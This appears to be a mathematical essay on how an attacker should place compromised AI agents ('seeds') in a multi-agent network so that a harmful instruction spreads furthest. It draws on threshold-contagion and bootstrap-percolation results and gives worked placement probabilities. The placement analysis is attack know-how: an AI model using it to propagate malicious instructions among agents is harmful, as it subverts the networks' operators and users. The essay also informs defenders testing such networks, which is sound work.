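# Whether compromised AI agents spread a harmful instruction further when they sit in one community

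## Thresholds, seeds and reinforcement

A network of AI agents is a set of programs, each running on a language model, that read one another's output and act partly on it. Companies build such networks for work too large for one agent. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a network that solved a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let each agent message the others in its group. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. Partway through, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and prompted the agents with them.

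Those agents were doing mathematics, but a channel that carries a useful lemma between agents can also carry a harmful instruction if somebody has compromised a few of them so that they repeat it. How far the instruction travels depends on how the other agents respond. Some may act as soon as one contact passes it on, while others may act only after several contacts have repeated it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found this sort of caution in language-model agents given harmless claims about tomorrow's temperature. The agents mostly declined a claim when few of their ten peers had accepted it, and mostly accepted it once enough peers had.

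This kind of caution protects well against one compromised agent, but its protection against several depends on where they sit. An attacker who controls six agents and wants to do the most damage must choose whether to put them all in one team or one in each of six teams. In one team, they can back one another up in front of the same colleagues. Spread across six teams, they reach more colleagues, but each colleague hears the instruction from only one contact and may ignore it.

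### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on how habits, products and rumours spread among people. A network consists of agents and the links between them, and two linked agents are each other's contacts. A *seed* is an agent that carries the instruction from the start, which here means a compromised agent. Any other agent *adopts* when it accepts the instruction, and from then on its contacts see it as a carrier too. In the basic models, an agent never gives up the instruction once it has it. A *community* is a group of agents with more links among themselves than to the rest of the network. OpenAI's groups are close to the extreme case, because their members could message only each other.

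The simplest model of a cautious agent is the *r-threshold rule*, under which an agent adopts once at least r of its contacts have adopted. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, use this rule to study where to place seeds. An agent with two contacts that have adopted will therefore adopt if r = 1 but not if r = 3. The spread stops when no remaining agent has r contacts that have adopted. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, prove for a broad class of threshold models that delaying some adoptions does not change the final set of adopters, even if some agents check their messages every second and others every hour.

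Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish two ways of spreading. In a *simple contagion* one exposure can be enough, and further sources add no special force. In a *complex contagion* adoption becomes much more likely after exposure to several different contacts. Repeated contact with one person can raise the chance of passing on a simple contagion, but a complex contagion needs several people (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018, *Complex Contagions*). Their review gives a few reasons why people delay adopting something. A fax machine is useless until others own one. Doctors have put off using an approved new technology until they saw several colleagues use it, because they feared stepping outside accepted practice. The doctors are the better analogy for an agent that treats agreement among its contacts as evidence. Such an agent must be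 able to tell its contacts apart, or it may mistake five messages from one compromised contact for messages from five different contacts.

When r is 2 or more, the r-threshold rule is the most extreme form of complex contagion, because the chance of adoption jumps from zero to one at the r-th contact. Adoption is less abrupt in measured agents, so it helps to define reinforcement without a sharp threshold.

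### What one more seed adds

Write σ(S) for the number of agents that have adopted by the end, seeds included, when the seeds are the set S. If chance plays a part in adoption, σ(S) is the expected number. The gain from one further seed v is then σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S). Spread is *submodular* if this gain never grows as the set of existing seeds grows. In symbols, for every set S, every larger set T that contains S, and every agent v outside T,

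σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

Under submodular spread, seeds have diminishing returns. Each seed can add less when others reach the same agents, but seeds together never reach more agents on average than the sum of what each would reach alone.

The inequality can fail with only three agents. In one example, agent C has two contacts, A and B, which are not linked to each other.

| Seeds | Final adopters if r = 1 | Final adopters if r = 2 |
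|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |

When r = 2, seeding A or B alone converts nobody, because C needs two carriers and sees only one. Seeding both converts C. With S = ∅, T = {A} and v = B, the left side of the inequality is 1 − 0 = 1, since B adds only itself. The right side is 3 − 1 = 2, since B adds itself and C. Submodularity would require 1 ≥ 2, so it fails here. When r = 1, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0, because A has already reached everyone, so the inequality holds.

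In the row for A and C, the two seeds are next to each other but convert nobody, because B's only contact is C. The extra adopter comes from a contact that two seeds share, whether or not the seeds are adjacent. Neighbouring seeds in a tightly knit team usually share contacts, which is the reason to expect a team to be a good place for several seeds.

### The first-step test

For agents without a sharp threshold, let f(m) be the chance that an agent adopts after exposure to m different carriers, and suppose that f(0) = 0, so that nobody adopts unprompted. An attacker has two seeds, and each can reach one agent. If both reach the same agent, the expected number of new adopters is f(2). If they reach two different agents, it is f(1) + f(1). Concentration therefore wins the first step only if

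f(2) > 2f(1).

Since f(0) = 0, this amounts to saying that the second exposure adds more than the first did. (If agents do sometimes adopt unprompted, the agent that neither seed reaches has a chance f(0) as well, and the condition becomes f(2) + f(0) > 2f(1).)

Concentrated seeds do better only if two exposures are more than twice as likely to succeed as one, or f(2) > 2f(1). This is stricter than requiring two exposures to work better than one, which is true of nearly everything that spreads. If each exposure independently succeeds with chance p, then f(2) = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is always below 2p, so exposing two agents once each is better than exposing one agent twice, however small p is. If a single exposure already works more than half the time, the condition cannot hold, because 2f(1) is above 1. An agent with f(1) = 0.3 and f(2) = 0.5 responds to a second exposure, but dispersed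 seeds still do better, with 0.6 expected successes to 0.5. With f(1) = 0.1 and f(2) = 0.5, concentrated seeds do better, by 0.5 to 0.2.

Real seeds have more than one contact. If two seeds each have d contacts and share s of them, the expected number of first-step adopters is s·f(2) + 2(d − s)·f(1), against 2d·f(1) if they share none. The difference is s × [f(2) − 2f(1)], so its sign still depends on whether f(2) exceeds 2f(1), and the number of shared contacts only scales it. If the two seeds are also linked to each other, one of each seed's d contacts is already compromised, and the concentrated arrangement loses a further 2f(1). With f(1) = 0.1, f(2) = 0.5 and four shared contacts, that would cut its advantage from 1.2 adopters to 1.0.

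With more seeds, the best placement depends on f(m)/m, the yield per seed when m seeds reach the same agent. Under an r-threshold rule, this yield peaks at m = r, and any further seeds are wasted on that agent. Two seeds therefore have no effect on agents with r = 3, whether placed together or apart, and the test at m = 2 shows a tie. That test can also miss reinforcement when the response is gradual. If f(1) = 0.3, f(2) = 0.5 and f(3) = 0.95, two seeds should be placed apart, but three should be placed together, since 0.95 is more than 3 × 0.3.

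There is some evidence that people pass the test. Schoenebeck and Tao (2017), in *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, cite studies of online communities, viral marketing and Twitter in which the second adopting contact had, on average, more influence than the first. Researchers can measure f directly for language-model agents, though one curve may not fit every agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that the response depends on both how many contacts an agent has and how many of them have adopted. They measured the chance of adoption at a single decision, but an agent that decides again whenever another contact adopts gets several such chances. The single-decision figure is the right one for two seeds that are both active from the start.

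The test covers only one round of spread, so it doesn't measure whether the new adopters go on to convert others. A concentrated set of seeds that converts more agents than a scattered set in the first round may then run out of agents to convert in its community.

### Why the linear threshold model is submodular

The best-known threshold model, the linear threshold model that Kempe and colleagues analyse, is submodular. In this model, every contact w of an agent v has a weight, and the weights around v add up to at most 1. Agent v also has a threshold between 0 and 1, and adopts when the total weight of its contacts that have adopted reaches that threshold. This resembles an agent waiting for reinforcement, but differs because the model draws each threshold uniformly at random, independently for each agent.

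If an agent has four contacts of weight 1/4 each, one adopting contact is enough when its threshold is below 1/4, two are needed when the threshold is between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. These four cases are equally likely, so before the threshold is drawn, the first contact to adopt has a 1/4 chance of tipping the agent, and the second adds another 1/4. Therefore f(2) = 2f(1) exactly, and the first-step test gives a tie. Some agents do wait for reinforcement, but on average as many agents need only one contact as need exactly two.

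The three agents from before show what happens after the first step. Suppose C gives A and B weight 1/2 each, and A and B each give C weight 1. Half the time, C's threshold is low enough for one contact to convert it, so seeding A reaches all three agents and adding B gains nothing. Otherwise C needs both contacts, so A converts nobody and adding B gains two adopters. On average, seeding A alone ends with (3 + 1)/2 = 2 adopters, and by symmetry so does seeding B alone. Seeding both ends with 3. B therefore adds 2 adopters on its own and 1 once A is seeded, so its gain does not grow when A is added, as submodularity requires.

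Kempe and colleagues prove this for every network by restating the model. Instead of drawing a threshold, each agent picks at most one of its contacts at random, with probability equal to that contact's weight, and adopts if and only if the contact it picked adopts. The restated process gives the same distribution of final adopters. Once every agent has picked, each seed reaches a fixed set of agents along the chains of picks, and the number of final adopters is the size of the union of those sets. A new seed adds only the agents that no earlier seed had reached, so its gain never grows as seeds accumulate. The number of adopters is therefore submodular for any fixed set of picks. Since σ is the average of that number over all possible picks, and an average of submodular functions is submodular, σ is submodular too.

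A more general theorem gives the reason for measuring f. Mossel and Roch (2009), in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, proved that if every agent's response has diminishing returns, and thresholds are random as above, then the spread across the whole network also has diminishing returns. Chen (2026), in *The Local-to-Global AD-k Conjecture is Resolved*, extends the result to higher-order versions of the same property. If S is the set of contacts that have already adopted, and u and v are two more contacts, then Chen's local condition for diminishing returns is that the second-order difference f(S ∪ {u, v}) − f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S ∪ {v}) + f(S) is never positive. When S is empty and all contacts are alike, this difference is f(2) − 2f(1), the same quantity as in the first-step test.

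If no agent ever gives a later contact more weight than an earlier one, spread is submodular, and seeds cannot reinforce each other on any network, however tight its communities. An attacker with two seeds may still do better to put both in the same community if it is much larger than the others, say a thousand members against three each, because there are more agents to reach there.

If every agent has the same threshold, say two contacts, the averaging that helped in the linear threshold model no longer applies. Agents could plausibly share a threshold if they all run on the same model with the same system prompt.

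### What greedy selection guarantees

Choosing the best k seeds exactly is computationally intractable on large networks, even in the linear threshold model. The standard substitute is greedy selection, which starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the agent that increases σ most, given the seeds already chosen, until there are k. Kempe and colleagues show that when spread is submodular, seeds chosen this way reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k seeds would reach, less a small error from estimating σ by simulation.

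At any stage, adding all k seeds from the best set would close the gap between the current spread and the best possible one. Under submodularity, the seeds' separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well as that seed, so after k rounds at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

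The step about separate gains fails under reinforcement. The r = 2 example shows this if we add to A, B and C a separate community of 1,000 agents, in which seeding two members, X and Y, would make everyone else adopt. Seeding any one agent alone gains only that agent as an adopter, so the greedy procedure's first choice is random. If it picks A, then adding B gains two adopters and adding X gains one, so it picks B. It finishes with 3 adopters, whereas seeding X and Y would have produced 1,000.

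Better algorithms do not fix this in general. Kempe and colleagues prove that with fixed thresholds, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a spread within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best possible in a network of n agents, for any ε above zero. Even that guarantee would be nearly worthless for large n. Schoenebeck and Tao study responses in which the second contact has more effect than the first and later contacts have less and less. They show that for any such response, even one that only just fails to be submodular, it is NP-hard to approximate the best spread to within a factor of some power of n. These are worst-case results, however, on networks built to be difficult. A crude rule may do very well on other networks, and Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that for one family of random networks the best rule is to put every seed in a single community.

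Testing an agent network by compromising one agent at a time and recording how far the instruction travels is equivalent to the first step of greedy selection, and it has the same weakness. If every agent needs two compromised contacts before it adopts the instruction, the test would correctly detect no spread from any position, but it would not show what happens when two agents in the same team are compromised.

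### Three comparisons that look alike

The word "clustered" turns up in two different debates, and a finding from one of them often gets quoted in the other.

A comparison of *clustered with dispersed seeds* tests whether a fixed number of compromised agents, the seeds, does more harm in one community or spread out. The network stays the same, and only the seeds' positions change.

A larger literature varies the links, comparing clustered networks with random ones. In a clustered network, an agent's contacts tend to be contacts of each other, regardless of where the seeds are. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) says earlier work on the fixed-threshold model concluded that complex contagions spread more easily on clustered networks, and examines whether that holds when adoption is somewhat random. The practical question in that paper is how to intervene on a network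 to speed up or slow down a contagion. Banerjee and Moghaddas made the same kind of comparison with language-model agents, randomly rewiring a ring of agents while keeping the average number of links fixed.

A ring shows the difference between comparing seed positions and comparing networks. Suppose each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and r = 2. Two adjacent seeds convert the agent next to them, which is linked to both. That agent and the nearer seed convert the next one along, and the instruction spreads all the way round. If the seeds are instead more than four places apart on the same ring, no agent is linked to both, so no other agent adopts. The network itself changes if the seeds stay adjacent but the links are rewired at random. In a large network, the two seeds will then probably share no contact, and the spread will probably stop at once. Both results depend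 on shared contacts, but knowing that the instruction spreads further on the ring than on the rewired network doesn't help in choosing between seed positions on the ring, because some of them spread it to no one.

The remaining comparison is between *hubs and ordinary agents*, where a hub has far more contacts than most agents. A hub exposes more agents, which helps the instruction spread under simple contagion. Under complex contagion, which requires more than one exposure, a hub may expose each agent only once. Guilbeault and colleagues report simulations by Kuhlman and co-workers that compared the agents with the most contacts against agents from the network's "20-core", the part left after repeatedly deleting everyone with fewer than 20 remaining links. Seeds from the core set off large cascades more effectively because they were more likely to be adjacent and so reinforce each other.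 However, hubs often share contacts as well, so if seeds at hubs do great damage, the cause may be the number of agents they reach or the overlap between their contacts. Separating the two requires comparing clustered and dispersed seeds that have equally many contacts.

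## The proof that one community is the best place for all seeds

Schoenebeck and colleagues study random networks whose communities have no hubs, so all members of a community have about the same number of contacts. When the communities are also alike, one placement of seeds can do better than another only because of the contacts that the seeds share. They prove that if agents follow the r-threshold rule, no placement does better than putting every seed in the same community. The theorem applies to very large networks and requires several fairly demanding conditions.

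### The network and the attacker's knowledge

The networks come from a *stochastic hierarchical blockmodel*, a model that draws links at random when communities sit inside larger groups. Schoenebeck and colleagues illustrate it with American cities in slides on the theorem. Boston and New York belong to the east coast, Seattle and San Francisco to the west coast, and both coasts to the country. Two people in Boston are the most likely to know each other, a person in Boston and one in New York are less likely to, and a person in Boston and one in Seattle are the least likely. For AI agents, the groups might be teams, departments and a company.

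Each group has its own link probability. Two agents are linked with the probability of the smallest group that contains them both, independently of all other pairs. The communities are the groups that contain no other groups.

The attacker knows how large the groups are and how densely they are linked, but not which agents are linked to which, roughly like somebody who has an organisation chart but no message logs. Members of a community are therefore interchangeable to the attacker, who decides only how many seeds to put in each community, and σ is now an average over all the networks that the model might draw. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can see the links and could pick agents that share unusually many contacts.

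### Three kinds of community

Suppose a community has m agents, and any two of them have a link with probability p. The theorem ranks communities by the quantity

m·p^r.

An agent is linked to all r chosen seeds with probability p^r, so the r seeds can immediately convert m·p^r agents on average (this counts the seeds among the m agents, which makes no difference when m is large). When r = 2, m·p^r is the average number of contacts two seeds share, which was s in the first-step test. The attacker should put all the seeds in the community where m·p^r is largest.

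The best community is not necessarily the biggest. If each agent has d = mp contacts, the quantity equals d^r / m^(r−1), which for r = 2 is d²/m. This is 1 both for a community of 10,000 agents with 100 contacts each and for one of 2,500 agents with 50 contacts each. Given the same number of contacts per agent, the quantity is higher in the smaller community, because two seeds are more likely to share contacts there.

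Physicists introduced the r-threshold process in 1979 as a simplified model of magnetic systems and called it bootstrap percolation. In *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph $G_{n,p}$*, Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2010) worked out how it behaves in a single community of the kind described here. They think it suits rumours and beliefs better than ordinary diseases, and cite Lewis Carroll's rule "What I tell you three times is true", which is the case r = 3.

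Their results separate three densities, according to what happens to m·p^r as the community grows.

In a *supercritical* community, m·p^r grows without limit. Any r seeds then convert every member, with probability approaching 1.

In a *critical* community, p stays near c·m^(−1/r) for some constant c, so m·p^r stays near c^r. A fixed number of seeds, at least r, will either convert a few agents and stop or convert everyone. Both outcomes keep a positive probability however large the community is.

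In a *subcritical* community, m·p^r shrinks towards zero, and a fixed number of seeds will almost certainly convert nobody.

A larger attack can still spread through a subcritical community. For r = 2, Janson and colleagues' formula gives a critical number of about 1/(2mp²) randomly chosen seeds, or roughly 50 in a community of 10,000 agents with ten contacts each. The final number of adopters is at most about twice the number of seeds when there are clearly fewer seeds than this. With clearly more, nearly every agent adopts, and the exceptions are mainly agents with too few contacts (fewer than two) to ever adopt.

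A critical community must also be much denser when the threshold is higher. Each agent must have on the order of m^(1−1/r) contacts. In a community of 10,000, this is about 100 contacts for r = 2, 460 for r = 3 and 1,000 for r = 4. So a community of very cautious agents is critical only if each agent reads the output of a sizeable share of the others.

### The conditions

The theorem assumes the following, where n is the number of agents in the whole network:

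- All agents have the same threshold r, and r is at least 2.
- The number of seeds stays fixed as the network grows.
- Each community is a fixed share of the network, so communities grow along with it.
- Links inside a group are far denser than links between groups. More exactly, each group's link probability becomes negligible next to that of the groups directly inside it. Schoenebeck and colleagues call this proper separation.
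- Even the sparsest links, those between the most distant communities, have a probability well above n^(−(1+1/r)).

The last two conditions set an upper and a lower limit on the link probability between communities, but a wide range of values satisfies both. For r = 2 and a network of 40,000 agents in four communities of 10,000, the lower limit, n^(−3/2), is about one in eight million. If the link probability is 1 in 100 inside a community and 1 in 100,000 between communities, the first is a thousand times the second, and the second is still about 80 times the lower limit.

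The proof assumes that all agents have the same threshold, and the problem changes a good deal without that assumption. Schoenebeck and Tao had studied the same family of networks before and found, according to the slides, that if agents may have different thresholds, choosing seeds is as hard to approximate as on networks in general. They trace the difficulty to influence that runs in both directions between groups. For a variant in which influence runs only one way, they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best seeds. A network in which managers' output reaches their teams, and nothing comes back, would be closer to that variant.

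### Why only the first takeover matters

The proof begins by reducing the total spread to a yes-or-no event. Suppose that the instruction has already taken over one community of m agents, and that an agent elsewhere has a link to each of those agents with probability q. That outside agent then has mq contacts among the adopters on average. If mq is small, the chance that it has at least r of them is about (mq)^r / r!. Another community of the same size therefore contains about

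m · (mq)^r / r!

agents that will adopt because of outside contacts alone.

This number grows without limit exactly when q is well above m^(−(1+1/r)), which gives the last condition on the list. With m = 10,000, r = 2 and q = 1 in 100,000, an agent in the next community has on average 0.1 contacts in the community that fell. About 47 of the 10,000 agents there have two or more such contacts, and they all adopt. If the next community is critical, 47 adopters are far more than enough to make it fall. Janson and colleagues proved that a critical community falls with probability approaching 1 once the number of seeds in it grows without limit, and here the agents converted from outside act as the seeds.

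So once one critical community falls, all the critical and supercritical ones do. Whether subcritical communities also fall depends on their links, not on which community fell first. The final number of adopters is therefore tiny if no community falls, and otherwise large and nearly the same for every placement. To maximise σ, the attacker only has to maximise the chance that at least one community falls.

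Proper separation makes that chance easy to write down. Before any community has fallen, seeds in two communities could in principle help each other, because an agent might have one seed as a contact in its own community and another outside it. For r = 2 and one seed in each community, the expected number of such agents in either community is m·p·q. In the example that is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.001, compared with an expected one agent in contact with both seeds when they are in the same community. As the network grows, this cross-community help vanishes and the communities succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of their separate chances of failing.

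### A community as a random walk

The remaining step is to calculate the chance that k seeds fail in one critical community. Janson and colleagues do this by changing the order in which agents adopt, which does not affect the final set of adopters. They put the seeds in a queue, then remove one adopter at a time and give a mark to each of its contacts. An agent that receives its r-th mark adopts and joins the queue. The spread has stopped when the queue is empty.

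The useful feature is how many agents join at each step. When the i-th adopter hands out its marks, an agent joins if it already had exactly r − 1 marks from the i − 1 adopters before it and now gets one more. There are C(i−1, r−1) ways to choose which earlier adopters gave those marks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For each choice, the r links needed are all present with probability p^r. With about m agents still available, the expected number of newcomers is close to

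C(i−1, r−1) · m·p^r = C(i−1, r−1) · c^r.

In a large community the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with this mean, the usual distribution for a count of many independent and unlikely events. The length of the queue is therefore a random walk that starts at k and, at every step, loses one agent and gains a Poisson number of newcomers. The seeds fail if the queue reaches zero; otherwise everyone in the community adopts.

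The mean rises over time because each adopter leaves more agents one mark short of adopting. The spread is most likely to fail in the first few steps, which bring in few new adopters or none, and it is hard to stop after that.

### Four seeds, worked through

If r = 2 and p = m^(−1/2), then c = 1. With m = 10,000, each agent has about 100 contacts. The mean number of newcomers at step i is then i − 1, or 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. These figures are a new calculation from the random-walk formula, and they are limits for large communities.

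With two seeds, the first seed only hands out marks. The second converts a Poisson number of agents with mean 1. That number is zero, meaning no agent has both seeds as contacts, with probability e^(−1), or 0.368. The second seed converts exactly one agent with the same probability. That agent then converts nobody on its turn with probability e^(−2), or 0.135, so this case adds 0.050 to the chance of failure. All the longer ways of dying out add less than 0.007 in total. Two seeds therefore fail with probability 0.424, and in most of those cases they never convert anyone.

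| Seeds in the community | Chance that they fail | Chance that the last seed tips the community, if the others failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.952 |

The right-hand column comes from dividing each failure probability by the one above it. Three seeds fail 13.6% as often as two (0.058/0.424), so if two seeds would have failed, adding a third succeeds 86.4% of the time.

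In a network with four such communities, placing all four seeds in one community takes it over about 99.7% of the time. Placing two seeds in each of two communities takes over at least one of them 82% of the time, since both pairs fail with probability 0.424² = 0.18. Placing one seed in each community never succeeds, because the first convert in a community needs two seeds there.

The gaps depend heavily on how many contacts agents have. The next table shows the same calculation for 10,000-agent communities in which agents have half (c = 0.5) or twice (c = 2) as many contacts.

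| Placement of four seeds | 50 contacts each | 100 contacts each | 200 contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one community | 54% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| Three in one, one in another | 23% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| Two in each of two | 9% | 82% | 99.97% |
| One in each of four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each agent has 50 contacts, four seeds in one community are about six times as likely to succeed as two pairs in separate communities. With 200 contacts each, splitting the seeds into pairs barely lowers the attacker's chance of success. Adding seeds also shrinks the difference. With six seeds and 100 contacts per agent, an attacker would succeed 99.7% of the time by placing three seeds in each of two communities, and 92% of the time by placing two in each of three. Placing one seed per community still has almost no chance of success. The theorem's ranking of placements holds in all these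 cases, but it matters most when the attacker has barely enough seeds to succeed.

### Why each further seed is likelier to succeed

The rising right-hand column of the first table is the heart of the proof. Write P(k) for the chance that k seeds fail in a critical community. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that for every k from r − 1 upwards,

P(k+2) · P(k) < P(k+1)².

Dividing both sides by P(k+1)·P(k) gives P(k+2)/P(k+1) < P(k+1)/P(k). Each ratio is the chance that one more seed fails given that the seeds before it failed, so this chance falls with every seed added.

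Intuitively, seeds that fail still help later ones, because they leave behind agents with r − 1 marks, each of which needs only one more contact to adopt. This argument is incomplete, because the earlier seeds' failure is also evidence that they left rather few such agents behind. Schoenebeck and colleagues deal with this by using a *coupling*, a technique that runs two random processes on the same random draws so that they can be compared case by case.

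The proof compares two ways to place 2k + 2 seeds in two identical communities with no links between them. Placement A puts k + 2 seeds in the first community and k in the second, while placement B puts k + 1 in each. The aim is to show that both communities fail less often under A than under B. Each placement has two queues, one per community. If both placements use the same draws, A's first queue is always one agent longer than B's, and A's second queue is always one agent shorter. The newcomers arrive one at a time until one of two things happens.

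In one case, A's first queue becomes exactly one agent longer than its second, with lengths s + 1 and s. B's queues then have lengths s and s + 1. From this point on, we give B the same draws as A with the two communities swapped. Whatever happens to A then also happens to B, so neither placement has an advantage.

In the other case, A's second queue empties first. A then has s + 1 agents waiting in the first community and none in the second, while B has s in the first and one in the second. The first community continues on the same draws in both placements. If B's queue there never empties, A's doesn't either, and both placements succeed. If B's queue there does empty, each placement has one agent left. A's last agent is in the first community, where many adopters have already handed out marks. B's is in the second community, which hasn't changed in the meantime and has fewer marked agents.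 A's last agent therefore converts more agents on average and is more likely to keep the spread going.

A thus never does worse than B, and it does better in some cases. For a pair of identical communities, moving a seed from the one with fewer seeds to the one with more lowers the chance that both fail. If the two have equally many, moving a seed in either direction helps. (When both communities have so few seeds that even the larger group stays below r after the move, nothing changes, because failure is certain either way.)

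To prove the theorem, we start from any placement and suppose that every community is as dense as the densest one. This cannot raise the chance of failure, since extra links never stop anyone from adopting. We then move the seeds one by one into a single community, and no move raises the chance of failure. All the seeds end up in the community where m·p^r is largest, with a chance of failure no higher than that of the original placement.

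The argument would not apply if r = 1. Janson and colleagues recall a standard result that, in a sparse network where a fraction ρ of the agents forms one large connected cluster, k random seeds all miss the cluster with probability (1 − ρ)^k. Each further seed then has the same chance of missing as the one before, so moving seeds between identical communities would not change the chance of reaching at least one such cluster. For submodular models generally, Schoenebeck and colleagues advise in their slides spreading the seeds out.

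### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem identifies one best placement, but others may tie with it. In a supercritical network, r seeds in any supercritical community almost surely take it over, so the remaining seeds can go anywhere. If every community is subcritical, a fixed number of seeds fails wherever the attacker puts them. A finding that concentrated and divided seeds do equal damage is therefore consistent with the theorem.

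The theorem requires proper separation, but putting all the seeds in one community can also be best without it. In *Bootstrap percolation on the stochastic block model*, Torrisi, Garetto and Leonardi (2022) study two communities whose inner and outer link probabilities stay in proportion as the network grows, with the number of seeds growing too. Each community is subcritical in the sense used above, so they study how many seeds are needed before nearly everyone adopts. They prove that this number is a sharp threshold, and that nearly everyone adopts either in both communities or in neither. When the communities are alike, the attacker needs the fewest seeds if all of them are in one community and the most if they are split equally.

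Their formulas show how many extra seeds an attacker needs when the seeds are split. Suppose that r = 2, that each of two communities has 10,000 agents with about ten inner contacts each, and that links between the communities are a quarter as dense as those inside. On its own, one of these communities would need about 50 seeds. With both present, the large-network formulas give about 49 seeds if they all go in one community, and about 64 if half go in each. An attacker with 55 seeds could thus expect to convert nearly all 20,000 agents by concentrating the seeds, but few beyond the seeds by dividing them equally. When the two communities differ in size but have the same link probability, Torrisi and colleagues find that seeding the larger one takes the fewest seeds, which agrees with the ranking by m·p^r. *Bootstrap percolation on the stochastic block model with k communities* (Torrisi,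 Garetto and Leonardi, 2018) extends the sharp threshold to any fixed number of communities.

Simulations on a sparser network gave the opposite result. *Beyond Individual Influence* (2026) compares several methods of choosing seeds when an agent needs four active neighbours, with budgets such as 3% or 5% of the agents. The method that concentrated the seeds in cliques or dense cores did worst in every scenario. VoteRank, which scatters the seeds by penalising the neighbours of agents already chosen, did best in runs without random noise, particularly with small budgets. The paper attributes the poor performance of concentrated seeds to their forming "bunkers", which are stable inside but cut off from the rest of the network.

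This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a sparse network with a threshold of four is unlikely to meet its conditions. A community of 10,000 agents would need about 1,000 contacts per agent to do so. The theorem also assumes that seeds are placed at random within one large community, where hardly any of them are linked to each other and most of their contacts are still unconverted. In a clique, all the seeds are linked to each other, so many of their links go to agents that are already compromised. "Put the seeds close together" is therefore a poor summary of what Schoenebeck and colleagues proved.

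Small networks are a separate difficulty, because every step of the proof relies on large numbers. With 30 agents in three teams of ten and r = 2, the density that corresponds to c = 1 is p = 0.32, or just under three contacts per agent within the team. About one agent in six then has fewer than two contacts in its own team and cannot adopt through those contacts alone, so "everyone in the community adopts" no longer describes success well. Four seeds in one team also leave only six agents there to convert. The proof can ignore this effect because the seeds' share of the community vanishes in the limit.

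At this size, the weakest step is the spread from the first team to the others. Suppose an agent has a link to each member of another team with probability 0.05, or half a contact there on average. Even if all ten members of the first team have adopted the instruction, there is a 41% chance that no agent in a given second team has two contacts among them. The instruction may then stay in the team where it started, so the number of teams that adopt it starts to matter, and an attacker may do better to divide the seeds among teams.

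## Weakly linked communities, where dividing the seeds can win

Suppose r = 2 and there are two teams of 100 agents, with every agent linked to all the others in its own team and to none in the other team. Any two seeds in a team convert the rest of it at once, because every other member is linked to both. An attacker with four seeds therefore converts all 200 agents by putting two in each team, but only 100 by putting all four in one team, because the third and fourth seeds convert no additional agents.

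The theorem about a single best community doesn't apply here, because it requires enough links between communities for the instruction to spread from the first compromised community and compromise the others. The number of links needed depends on where they end and on whether the community they lead to already contains a seed.

### What a single bridge can carry

A bridge is a link between agents in different communities. If the whole first team has adopted the instruction and one bridge connects it to agent X in the second, X has only one contact that has adopted and needs two, so the spread stops. Adding bridges doesn't change this if each ends at a different agent, even if 100 bridges pair every agent with one counterpart in the other team. If r were 1, one bridge would be enough.

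Three bridges are enough to spread the instruction between teams if they overlap. Suppose A and B are in the first team, X and Y are in the second, and the bridges are A–X, B–X and A–Y. Once the first team has adopted the instruction, X adopts it because two of its contacts, A and B, have done so. Y then adopts it from A and X, and X and Y together spread it to the rest of their team. The same three bridges also work in the other direction.

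If the bridges are placed at random, the spread crosses when two of them end at the same agent and at least one more ends at a different agent. This is the birthday problem with 100 possible birthdays. Twelve random bridges give about an even chance of crossing, and 25 give a 96% chance.

A lone seed in the second team changes the result. It cannot convert anyone by itself, but if X is connected to it and also has a bridge to the converted team, X has the two contacts it needs. The table shows the final number of adopters, assuming that the lone seed is not at the end of the only bridge.

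| Bridges between the teams | Four seeds in one team | Three and one | Two and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 101 | 200 |
| One | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 100, one per agent | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| A–X, B–X and A–Y | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Concentrated seeds can only draw level here, because two seeds are always enough to take a team.

### When two seeds may fail

Concentrating the seeds can convert more agents if two seeds sometimes fail to take over a community. In the earlier example of communities of 10,000 agents with 100 contacts each, two seeds took over a community 58% of the time and four seeds 99.7%. With two such communities and no bridges, however, four seeds in one community convert half of all agents on average, while two in each convert 58%. Dividing the seeds is more likely to take over neither community, but it can also take over both.

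The same random-walk calculation can include bridges. With 100 random bridges, about 100 agents in the second community have one contact in the first. Once the first community has adopted the instruction, each of these agents needs only one more adopting contact. Any adopter in the second community is linked to about one of them, so it converts about one more agent than it would without bridges. An average of 0.5 agents have two contacts in the first community, and such an agent adopts without any adopting contacts in its own. The table gives the average share of all 20,000 agents that adopt, calculated in the limit for large communities.

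| Average number of bridges | Four seeds in one community | Three and one | Two and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% | 58% |
| 100 | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| 200 | 91% | 93% | 82% |
| 300 | 99% | 94% | 82% |

A few hundred bridges are enough to reverse the ranking, even though each community has about 500,000 internal links. With an intermediate number of bridges, the uneven split does slightly better than the other placements. Three seeds are usually enough to spread the instruction through the first community, and the fourth helps it start spreading in the second.

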